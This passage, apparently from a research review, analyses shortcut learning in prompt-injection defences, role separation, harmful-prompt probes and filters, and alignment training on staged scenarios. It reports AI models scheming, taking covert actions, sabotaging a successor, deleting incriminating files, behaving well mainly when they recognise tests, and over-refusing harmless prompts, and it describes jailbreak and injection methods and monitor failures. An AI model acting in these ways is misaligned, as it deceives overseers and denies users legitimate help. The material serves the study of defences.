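For Llama-3, the two questions apparently differed in trust as well as position. A system message asked the model to answer both. The first was in the user's message, and the second was in a separate message labelled "input", which marks untrusted data in the format of Meta SecAlign, a later version of the defence. The rise from 6% to 90% could therefore be due to either difference or both. The omissions were still mistakes, since the trusted system message had asked for both answers, but the training examples had taught the models to disregard an extra question in the data.

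The original SecAlign recipe for Llama-3 puts untrusted data in the user message and has no "input" message. If the tested model was trained on that format, both questions were outside the trusted part, and the second was in a type of message absent from its training. Chen and colleagues warn that SecAlign models may do unpredictably worse in a different format.

The objection is weaker for Mistral. Both questions were in a single instruction block, followed by a request to answer both, and nothing marked the second as data. The SecAlign version still failed to answer the second one 89.6% of the time. However, the published recipe for Mistral marks the start of the data with only a space. A model trained that way would have to infer where the data began from order and wording, so it had little chance to learn a better method. The Mistral results are better evidence of a position shortcut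 than the more striking Llama-3 figure, but they may reflect the poor data marker more than this kind of training in general.

### When the user's request comes last

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by SecAlign's developers, gives clearer evidence. It reports that a defended model could return an empty reply to an ordinary request from a trusted user. This happened when the system message already contained instructions, so the user's request came last, where the injected instructions had been in training. The request was correctly labelled as trusted, so obeying the label can't explain the empty reply.

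In its training examples, Meta SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data instead of the end. It also replaces the collection's answers, which came from an older language model, with answers that the model being trained wrote before the defensive training. The next table shows the effect of each change on Llama-3.3-70B. AgentDojo tests an agent's use of software tools and WASP tests web navigation, and both were run without attacks here.

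| Position of injected instructions | Source of training answers | AgentDojo | WASP | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 59.8% | 62.2% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| End only (SecAlign) | Older model | 6.2% | 45.9% | 85.8% | 46.0% |
| End only | Model itself | 15.5% | 48.6% | 82.1% | 38.9% |
| Beginning or end | Older model | 15.5% | 48.6% | 85.9% | 50.5% |
| Beginning or end (Meta SecAlign) | Model itself | 84.5% | 59.5% | 85.9% | 48.0% |

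Changing only the position raised the AgentDojo score by 69 points when the answers were the model's own. General damage from fine-tuning can't account for that difference, because the answers and the amount of training were the same. Changing the position had a much smaller effect when the answers came from the older model, so the source of the answers mattered too, as it did in some of the experiments on safety preference data.

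The 69 points also overstate the shortcut's harm, because the final model did much better than the undefended one. Chen and colleagues found that defensive training had removed two of Llama-3.3's faults, failing to make usable tool calls and restarting them repeatedly, though they don't know why. Three other models lost 1.0 to 2.1 points on AgentDojo after the same training.

SecAlign also protects models against injected instructions that aren't at the end of a prompt. When Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with injected instructions in different places, SecAlign reduced the attacks' success rate from 64.0% to 6.5% at the end of the data, from 39.5% to 3.6% in the middle and from 54.7% to 11.0% at the beginning. If the model had learned only to ignore the end, it would have kept following instructions in the middle and at the beginning.

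Meta SecAlign models can also process instruction-like text without obeying it. When asked to reword commands, the defended 70B model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

### Trigger words

Li and colleagues also tested whether words common in attacks make a defence reject harmless text. They compared ordinary harmless prompts with 113 prompts from the NotInject test set that each contain three such words. The defences included five stand-alone filters, classifiers that screen prompts before the main model receives them. The researchers tested these filters again on the NotInject prompts with the attack-related words removed.

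| Model or filter | Ordinary prompts rejected | Trigger-word prompts rejected | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 2.2% | 7.1% | – |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% | – |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% | – |
| Mistral, undefended | 0.9% | 2.7% | – |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% | – |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
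| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

They conclude that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. However, the prompts contain three trigger words. The largest increase, LakeraGuard's 49 points, also comes from comparing two different sets of prompts. Removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's false-refusal rate by only about 11 points, so most of its increase had some other cause. The evidence is stronger for ProtectAIv2, whose rate fell by 30 points.

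The design also included matched control words, neutral technical terms of similar length and grammatical type. Li and colleagues write that these did not increase refusals, but they give no figures. Without those figures, it is hard to tell a reaction to particular words from a reaction to any odd insertion.

For the fine-tuned models, the evidence of a keyword shortcut is weak. Undefended Llama-3 rejected eight of the 113 prompts, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18, while Mistral with SecAlign rejected none. The test required these models to classify each prompt as an injection attempt or not, which neither defence trains them to do. Li and colleagues attribute the effect to stock attack phrases in the training data, but the injected instructions in StruQ and SecAlign were mostly ordinary requests from a public collection, so a model would have had little opportunity to learn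 suspicious vocabulary from them.

### Unfamiliar topics or general damage?

Li and colleagues designed the third test to show that defended models do worse on topics missing from their defensive training. They averaged accuracy over MMLU, GPQA and the AIME mathematics competition. Llama-3's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign.

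The paper describes these as results for single questions, but five of the six averages match those from the two-question test. Much of the apparent effect of topic therefore probably comes from counting the missing second answers again. Without a comparison with familiar topics, the results also can't show that unfamiliarity was the cause.

Accuracy on the first of the two questions is more informative, because the models usually answered it. On MMLU, Mistral's accuracy on first questions was 45.5% without a defence, 29.9% with StruQ and 30.8% with SecAlign, although both defended versions left fewer than 3% unanswered. A habit of skipping later questions does not explain why the defended versions gave more wrong answers to the first. The cause could be general damage from fine-tuning or, if the undefended model was given one question at a time, the extra difficulty of a two-question prompt.

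The developers' own tests used one instruction per prompt and showed smaller losses. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers with those of an older model, Chen and colleagues found that StruQ raised Llama's win rate from 67.2% to 67.6% and lowered Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%. They reported no loss for SecAlign on a later version of that test, but MMLU accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.1% for Llama-3 and from 62.7% to 59.5% for Mistral. Scores on two common-sense tests hardly changed.

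Other evaluations report different amounts of damage. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports losses of three to five points on two benchmarks for Llama-3-8B with either defence, and disputes the developers' claims that usefulness is unaffected. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) gives StruQ versions of Llama-3-8B scores of 50.4 and 51.2 on SEP, a test of instruction following on which 50 means no change. Chen and colleagues measured only 18.9 for their StruQ version on the same benchmark, so the damage seems to depend heavily on how developers train the model.

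MMLU covers 57 subjects, most of them unlike anything in the defensive training. If unfamiliar topics were the main problem, single-question MMLU scores should have fallen by much more than two or three points. Some general damage is likely, but a topic shortcut remains unproven. The larger losses appear when a prompt contains several legitimate instructions, a situation Chen and colleagues listed as untested when they introduced SecAlign.

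### Do models learn roles or positions?

Each part of a chat prompt has a role, such as system, user or tool, and developers want the model to give each role a different level of authority. But the system message usually comes first, so a model could learn to favour the first instruction without learning anything about roles.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving eight models pairs of incompatible requests, such as answering in plain prose and answering in JSON, a data format. In one condition, the first request was in the system message and the second was in the user's message. In the control condition, both were in the user's message, in the same order. Three models followed the first request more often when it came from the system, by 19 to 45 percentage points. Two showed almost no difference, and three, including two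 Llama models, followed it less often. Some models therefore use roles, but a developer can't assume that any particular model does.

Fine-tuning can even make a model less sensitive to roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of restrictions and then a sentence lifting them. A model that respects roles should accept that sentence from the system message but not from the user. Before fine-tuning, the model refused the restricted request 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message. After fine-tuning on examples of conflicting instructions, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, respectively.

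Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that it could not learn to recognise attacks. In each example, the user's text could be read as either data or a request, and the right answer treated it as data. After training, the model resisted 90% of one set of test attacks, up from 10%. But its output hardly changed when they swapped the system and user text, because it had learned to obey certain types of task regardless of which text they appeared in.

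Adding swapped examples to the training data largely fixed this, but exposed another shortcut: the model now gave extra weight to text near the start of the prompt. Inserting a few general sentences before the main system instruction reduced its success on one test from 100% to below 50%. Wang and colleagues got a similar effect by changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place in the prompt. This is much stronger evidence of a position shortcut than the two-question test, because the text stayed the same.

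Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect roles in the internal activity of four models. Each model was given identical text with different role labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the labels. When real user messages were relabelled as tool output, the probes still rated them 76–88% likely to be user text. In a separate test, the probe rated text as less like a system message the later it appeared, and adding system labels made no difference. Style and position thus affected the models' internal activity in much the same way as a role label, and often more strongly. A probe can detect a pattern that a model doesn't use, but injected commands also succeeded more often when the probe rated them as more like user text.

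One remedy is to make the role label clearer. Wang and colleagues left a large gap in the position numbers between system and user text, which raised Llama's resistance to one set of attacks from 33% to 62% and kept it at least as accurate on ordinary inputs as standard fine-tuning did. *ASIDE* (2025) instead rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that each token's embedding encodes its role. This separated instructions from data more clearly in several model families without reducing their general usefulness.

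Another remedy is to add hard positives. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between roles, while an attacking model kept devising new ones. To stop GPT-5-Mini from learning a rule such as refusing whenever a password comes up, they included harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. Its average score for putting the higher-ranking instruction first rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. On new harmless requests similar to those in training, its score rose from 79% to 100%. On harmless requests from another source, its score went from 91% to 90%, so the training neither noticeably increased refusals there nor reduced them.

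## Harmful-prompt classifiers that recognise the dataset

Developers can also leave the language model as it is and add a detector that flags harmful prompts. One kind of detector is a separate classifier, usually a smaller language model fine-tuned to label prompts as harmful or harmless. ProtectAIv2 and the other filters in the trigger-word test work this way. The other kind is a probe, like those that Ye and colleagues trained to detect roles. It reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A simple probe takes the activations h at one point in the prompt and calculates

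p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are the weights and the constant it learns in training.

Probes are popular partly because they need little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Developers also hope that a capable model already represents harmfulness internally, so a probe only has to find it. But a probe learns to use whatever in the activations best predicts the label, which may be the prompt's source rather than its harmfulness.

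### When the collection gives away the label

Developers usually train detectors on a combination of public prompt collections, many of which contain only one class. AdvBench, for example, consists entirely of harmful requests, and the Enron collection consists of ordinary office emails. Each collection has its own format, length and vocabulary, which can reveal the label just as a generator's artifacts can.

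In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them harmful. Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left six with only harmful prompts, five with only harmless prompts and six with both. The 11 single-class datasets held 61% of the prompts.

Suppose a classifier could recognise only which dataset a prompt came from, and scored each prompt by the share of harmful prompts in that dataset. Given the dataset sizes and harmful shares that Fomin reports, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly. Its AUC, the ranking measure used in the drug-decoy tests, would be about 0.97. Real classifiers could easily use the dataset's identity too. Fomin trained one to name a prompt's dataset from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and it was right 89% of the time.

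### Leaving out one dataset

Fomin then trained probes to detect harmful prompts and tested them in two ways. The first, standard cross-validation, mixes all the datasets, trains on four-fifths of the prompts and tests on the rest. The second trains on all but one of the datasets and tests on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

| Monitored model | AUC, standard test | AUC, one dataset left out |
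|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The scores in the last column are all below the 0.97 that the imaginary dataset recogniser would get on the standard test. They may slightly exaggerate the problem, because each one pools the outputs of 17 separately trained probes. Those outputs were not on a common scale, since the best cut-off between harmful and harmless varied from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets.

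Six datasets came with their own test prompts, which allow a comparison of the Llama probe's accuracy. The two columns of results use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Share harmful | Dataset included in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
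| Qualifire (mixed) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Safeguard (mixed) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron result looks like shortcut learning. Without Enron, the email collections left in the training data were almost entirely attacks, and the probe flagged about 17% of ordinary office emails. The Mosscap result is harder to interpret. All Mosscap prompts came with the same system message about a secret password, which would be an easy artifact to learn. But Mosscap was also the only large collection of password attacks, so leaving it out removed that kind of attack from training. Even a probe that had learned no shortcut might do worse on attacks it had never seen.

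Recognising the dataset can't explain the drops on the mixed datasets either, since it doesn't separate the harmful prompts in a dataset from the harmless ones. Those drops could come from artifacts within each dataset, or from differences between datasets in what counts as an attack.

### Features tied to one dataset

To examine what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents a single concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and measured how far each feature's weight depended on any one dataset:

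r = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w₋ᵢ / w,

where w is the feature's weight after training on everything and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is left out. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if r was 0.5 or less, meaning that leaving out some dataset at least halved its weight or reversed its sign. By this measure, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). The cut-off matters a good deal, as the share for Llama ranged from 14% to 56% with stricter and looser ones.

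A low r doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to harm. A feature that detects attempts to extract a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. Removing all 14 shortcut features also changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features caused the drop in performance.

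Fomin also tried to remove information about the dataset from the activations by deleting the 16 directions that best identified it. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Detection improved by 21 points on one collection of attacks and fell by 34 on another. Information about the dataset evidently overlaps with information about harm, as expected when each dataset specialises in one type of attack. Six other standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, changed accuracy by at most one point.

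### Removing the harm but keeping the wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied the extreme case, in which all the harmful prompts come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100%, so the wording alone was nearly enough to predict the label.

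The probes did far worse on unfamiliar datasets. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, with harmful questions from BeaverTails and harmless instructions from Alpaca, caught 41.7% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Fomin's probe for the same model, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 90.8%. Varied training data probably helps a lot, though only if it includes data similar to the test set. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, the two collections of direct harmful requests, the share caught fell from 71% to 45%.

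To test whether the probes were responding to harm or to wording, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect harm should label the original "harmful" and the rewritten version "harmless".

One probe for Gemma-3-4b, trained on AdvBench and the harmless collection Dolly, was 100% accurate on the original prompts but 27.5% accurate on versions rewritten to remove the harm. It labelled the other 72.5% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. Across 24 combinations of models and datasets, accuracy on the rewritten prompts ranged from 8% to 37%.

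The paper is confusing on this point because Wang and colleagues also predict that a probe with real understanding would score much lower on the rewritten prompts. That would be true only if "harmful" were still the correct answer, in which case 27.5% would be a good result. A follow-up test supports the first reading, in which "harmless" is the correct answer. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewritten prompts to change their sentence patterns, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the probes now correctly labelling the prompts as harmless.

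The probes had thus learned something about how the harmful collections were phrased. But the rewriting instructions called for substitutes that sounded or looked like the original words, so "launder money" could become "lauder clothes". Some of the rewritten prompts may have been unusually hard to classify because they were so odd or so close to the originals. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would provide another test. If the probes labelled the paraphrases as harmless, that would clearly show that their answers depended on wording.

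When Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on four of the original collections. The models could therefore recognise harm that the probes often missed in unfamiliar collections. This doesn't show how well the models would have judged the rewritten prompts.

### Over-refusal

Users mostly notice these shortcuts as over-refusal, when a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection of questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

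Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject test set in *InjecGuard* to measure over-refusal by prompt-injection filters. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in injection attacks than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three people with security expertise remove the irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and the researchers checked the prompts by hand.

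| Filter | NotInject prompts accepted | Other harmless prompts accepted | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| FMOPS | 5.6% | 34.6% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu compare ProtectAIv2's 56.6% to random guessing, but every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a filter that accepted everything would score 100%. Llama Guard 3 scored close to 100% but missed most attacks. PromptGuard, Deepset and FMOPS rejected most harmless prompts of any kind, so their low scores on NotInject are weak evidence that they react to particular words. ProtectAIv2 provides stronger evidence because its accuracy was 30 points lower on NotInject than on other harmless prompts.

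A filter's scores can also change with its version or settings. LakeraGuard rejected 42 of the 339 prompts in this test. Even if all 42 had been among the 113 prompts with three trigger words, it would have rejected 37% of those, below the 58.5% that Li, Yu and colleagues later measured on prompts of that kind.

The development of InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own filter, shows how synthetic negatives can cause over-refusal. To cover formats such as emails and spreadsheets, they added 435 attacks written by GPT-4o-mini to a training set of more than 76,000 examples. The filter then caught more attacks (76.0%, up from 70.2%) but accepted fewer NotInject prompts (64.3%, down from 75.2%).

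Li and Liu then gave the filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it labelled as attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless prompts containing those tokens, and they retrained the filter from scratch with these prompts added to the training data. Acceptance of NotInject prompts rose to 87.3%, and the filter caught slightly more attacks than before. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written the NotInject prompts, under much the same instructions, so the filter may partly have learned to accept the style of that model's harmless prompts. Acceptance of harmless prompts from other sources rose by only 4.4 points.

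Several newer safety classifiers do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard rejected none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5% of those with three, while Granite's rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. But these models mainly detect harmful content, so a word such as "ignore" is less likely to mislead them than to mislead a filter trained specifically on injections.

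### Crossing content with style

If attack-style wording appears only in harmful training examples, a model can learn to reject the style. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduces WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts and answers that separates style from harm by including all four combinations:

| | Plain wording | Attack-style wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 50,050 | 82,728 |
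| Harmless request | 50,050 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain prompts, including harmless ones that resemble harmful ones or discuss sensitive topics. Language models then rewrote the harmful and harmless prompts using jailbreak tactics, such as role-play, collected from real conversations. The harmless rewrites serve as hard positives.

The researchers used this data to train a chat model rather than a filter. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples and up to 50,000 from each of the four groups. Lower numbers are better throughout the table. The third column uses jailbreak templates written by people rather than by WildJailbreak's generator.

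| Safety data added | Harmful attack-style prompts that succeeded | Human-written jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless attack-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four groups | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Both harmful groups | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Both plain groups | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Both attack-style groups | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful attack-style only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |

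The model trained only on harmful prompts defended best against WildJailbreak's own attacks, but it refused more than half of the harmless prompts written in the same style. It refused only 10.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four groups, so its refusals depended more on the attack style than on sensitive words.

Adding harmless examples also improved the defence against jailbreaks written by people. One model was trained on both harmful groups and another on both attack-style groups, probably with the same number of safety examples. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded against the first model more than twice as often, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognise machine-written attacks. However, the model trained only on attack-style prompts answered 20.8% of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.1% for the model trained on all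 four groups.

Over-refusal nearly disappeared on the 250 harmless attack-style test prompts, but this result is less certain to carry over to real users because those prompts came from the same process as the training data. The balance between harmful and harmless prompts is also easy to lose when people reuse the data. The version of WildJailbreak in Fomin's benchmark had 2,210 prompts, 91% of them harmful.

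### Harmless examples in deployed classifiers

Developers of commercial systems now generate harmless examples alongside harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for classifiers that block help with chemical and other weapons. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and have a language model without safety training generate prompts and answers on both. They then vary the examples through translation, paraphrasing and jailbreak techniques, and add harmless prompts from outside contractors.

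In the version for chemical weapons, many of the permitted topics are easy to mistake for forbidden ones. They include school chemistry and subjects that repeat words from the forbidden list, such as purifying natural gas, scaling up agriculture and getting access to a college laboratory. Even requests about fake IDs and bank fraud count as harmless for this classifier, because other safeguards are meant to handle them. The classifier therefore can't do well just by reacting to chemistry or to criminal intent.

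An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic to Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which would have made it unusable. An improved version covering the same weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.7%, and the version for chemical weapons alone added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The researchers had also changed the cut-offs, the underlying model and the amount of data, so harmless examples explain only part of the improvement. The chemical-weapons system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training, compared with 14% without the classifiers, so it had not merely memorised the techniques it was trained on.

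Cunningham and colleagues later combined a probe with a separate classifier, both trained on this kind of synthetic data. The probe checks every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system averages their scores. The two were more effective together because they tended to make different mistakes. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. In an earlier test with Claude Sonnet 4, a probe alone missed only about 1.4% of attacks by people whose attempts were not used in training.

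This result is much better than Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, perhaps partly because the training data was broader. But probes can still fail on unfamiliar kinds of input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks did not generalise from short training prompts to long ones.

A low average refusal rate can also hide over-refusal of particular users, since most people never ask about dangerous chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found more false positives on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They suggest generating examples aimed at the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. That could be difficult. Sharma and colleagues had to discard supposedly harmless examples from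 an automated attack generator because many were so close to the forbidden topics that their labels had become unreliable.

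## Alignment training on staged scenarios and the recognition of tests

Alignment training aims to make AI agents behave as their developers want, even when misbehaving would help them reach a goal. Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, and waiting for it would be dangerous, so developers stage situations that tempt agents to misbehave.

A typical scenario gives the model a job at an invented company, some tools and a set of emails or files. This material gives the model a reason to misbehave, and the tools make it possible. In one scenario from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model learns that a compliance check could uncover its own misconduct, and it can delete the incriminating files. Developers can use such a scenario to test a model by counting how often it misbehaves, or to train it by scoring its actions and applying reinforcement learning.

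The actions in a staged scenario are the model's own, like the rejected answers in some safety preference data, but the written situation can contain artifacts, such as an implausible email or a suspiciously convenient tool. A model could learn to behave well only when a situation looks staged. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this shortcut possible.

### How this differs from a wrong label

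A classifier that relies on an artifact mislabels natural negatives because it hasn't learned what makes them bad. By contrast, a model that behaves well only in tests may be able to identify bad actions correctly and still take them elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive. Asking a model to label actions as good or bad could therefore miss the problem.

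Training on staged scenarios can't rule the shortcut out. Let R(x, a) be the score for taking action a in situation x, and let π(a|x) be the probability that the model takes it. Training on a set S of staged scenarios tries to maximise the average, over every x in S, of

Σₐ π(a|x) R(x, a).

This average doesn't include real situations outside S, just as a classifier's training loss doesn't depend on natural negatives. A model that always behaves well therefore gets the same score as one that behaves well only in scenarios like those in S.

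The incentive to use the artifact is weaker here, though. An artifact helps a classifier because it separates the positives from the negatives in the training data. If every scenario is staged and good behaviour always scores best, the staged appearance doesn't distinguish cases that reward different behaviour, and the model may learn to behave well everywhere. The artifact becomes useful if other training rewards bad behaviour, for instance if ordinary coding tasks sometimes reward cheating. The model can then score highly on both kinds of training by behaving differently in each.

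The tests are staged too, so they have the same weakness as the training. If a model misbehaves less often in tests after training, it may have improved, or it may have become better at recognising tests.

### The anti-scheming study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a joint study of training models not to scheme. A model schemes when it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information.

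The researchers trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, using deliberative alignment, in which a model learns a set of written rules and reasons about them before acting. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, and to refuse and raise the problem with people if it can't comply. The training used a narrow set of scenarios with incentives to break rules secretly.

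They then tested the models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these tests independently, using different methods, and they covered other kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the results:

| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Stated awareness before | Stated awareness after |
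|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

"Stated awareness" is the share of responses in which the model's written reasoning explicitly considers that it is being evaluated. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, even in tests unlike the training scenarios, so the models hadn't just learned the details of those scenarios. But the tests, like the training scenarios, were all staged.

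The researchers edited o3's reasoning partway through a task to find out whether awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being evaluated and less common when they added them, so recognising a test caused some of the good behaviour. In one test, o3 sometimes answered honestly only because it had correctly worked out that it was being tested for alignment.

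However, stated awareness can't explain most of the improvement in o3. Even if every o3 response that mentioned an evaluation after training would otherwise have been covert, covert actions would have reached at most 4.9%, compared with 13.0% before training. This assumes that both rates cover the same responses. The same calculation for o4-mini gives 5.8%, compared with 8.7% before training. Awareness that the models didn't mention could explain more, and these figures don't show how much. But Apollo Research found that the models often guessed an evaluation's purpose wrongly, and sometimes misbehaved even when they had guessed it correctly.

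OpenAI also tested the models on conversations representative of real use, where a typical deception is claiming to have fixed a user's code without having done so. Anti-scheming training reduced deception there from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI suggests that awareness of being evaluated may help explain why the improvement was smaller than in the staged tests, but cautions that it measured deception differently in the two settings. The conversations also involved a different kind of deception from the training scenarios, so the improvement may have been smaller because the training didn't cover it, not because the models recognised the staged tests.

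In another experiment, the researchers first gave o4-mini a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then applied the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the sabotage, but the researchers could still provoke it in some cases. They had not made the model resist the later training, which would have been a harder test. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that adversarial training can hide a planted behaviour instead of removing it.

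### Awareness also rises without safety training

The same study provides strong evidence against blaming staged scenarios for evaluation awareness. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities. The run included no safety or anti-scheming training, but stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. This 18.6-point rise was at least four times as large as the rise in either model after anti-scheming training.

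Models therefore don't need training on staged temptations to start recognising tests. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards models for passing automatic checks, and working out what is being checked helps them pass. In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that companies' ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward.

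This evidence also makes the smaller rises in o3 and o4-mini harder to interpret. Anti-scheming training also involves reinforcement learning, so awareness might have risen just as much with the same amount of training on ordinary tasks. Only a comparison with a model given that ordinary training could show how much the scenarios contributed.

The run without safety training is evidence only about how a model comes to recognise tests, not about how far its good behaviour depends on recognising them. Staged scenarios could still do harm, because a model could learn to recognise tests from capability training and then learn from staged scenarios to behave well when it recognises one.

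### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic investigated the second question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included some prompts resembling honeypots, Anthropic's term for scenarios that deliberately offer an opportunity for serious misbehaviour. The model's stated awareness of being tested grew during training. Internal features associated with fake or suspicious content also became more active when the model read honeypots, but hardly changed on ordinary documents. Anthropic also found comments about being tested in the training transcripts, mostly in scenarios about high-stakes decisions by agents. It suspects that its expanded safety training contributed, but doesn't have a complete explanation.

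Other organisations saw a similar increase. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when UK AISI asked the models to classify situations as tests or real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. Much of the increase may therefore come from the model mentioning tests more often rather than recognising them better.

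To measure how awareness of tests affects behaviour, Anthropic tried to suppress that awareness inside the model. Researchers identified 14 directions in the activations that seemed to represent tests or fiction. They found some by subtracting the activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from those for a prompt about testing. They then pushed the model's activations away from one direction at a time and repeated the tests. They included the older Sonnet 4 for comparison.

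| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved | With awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
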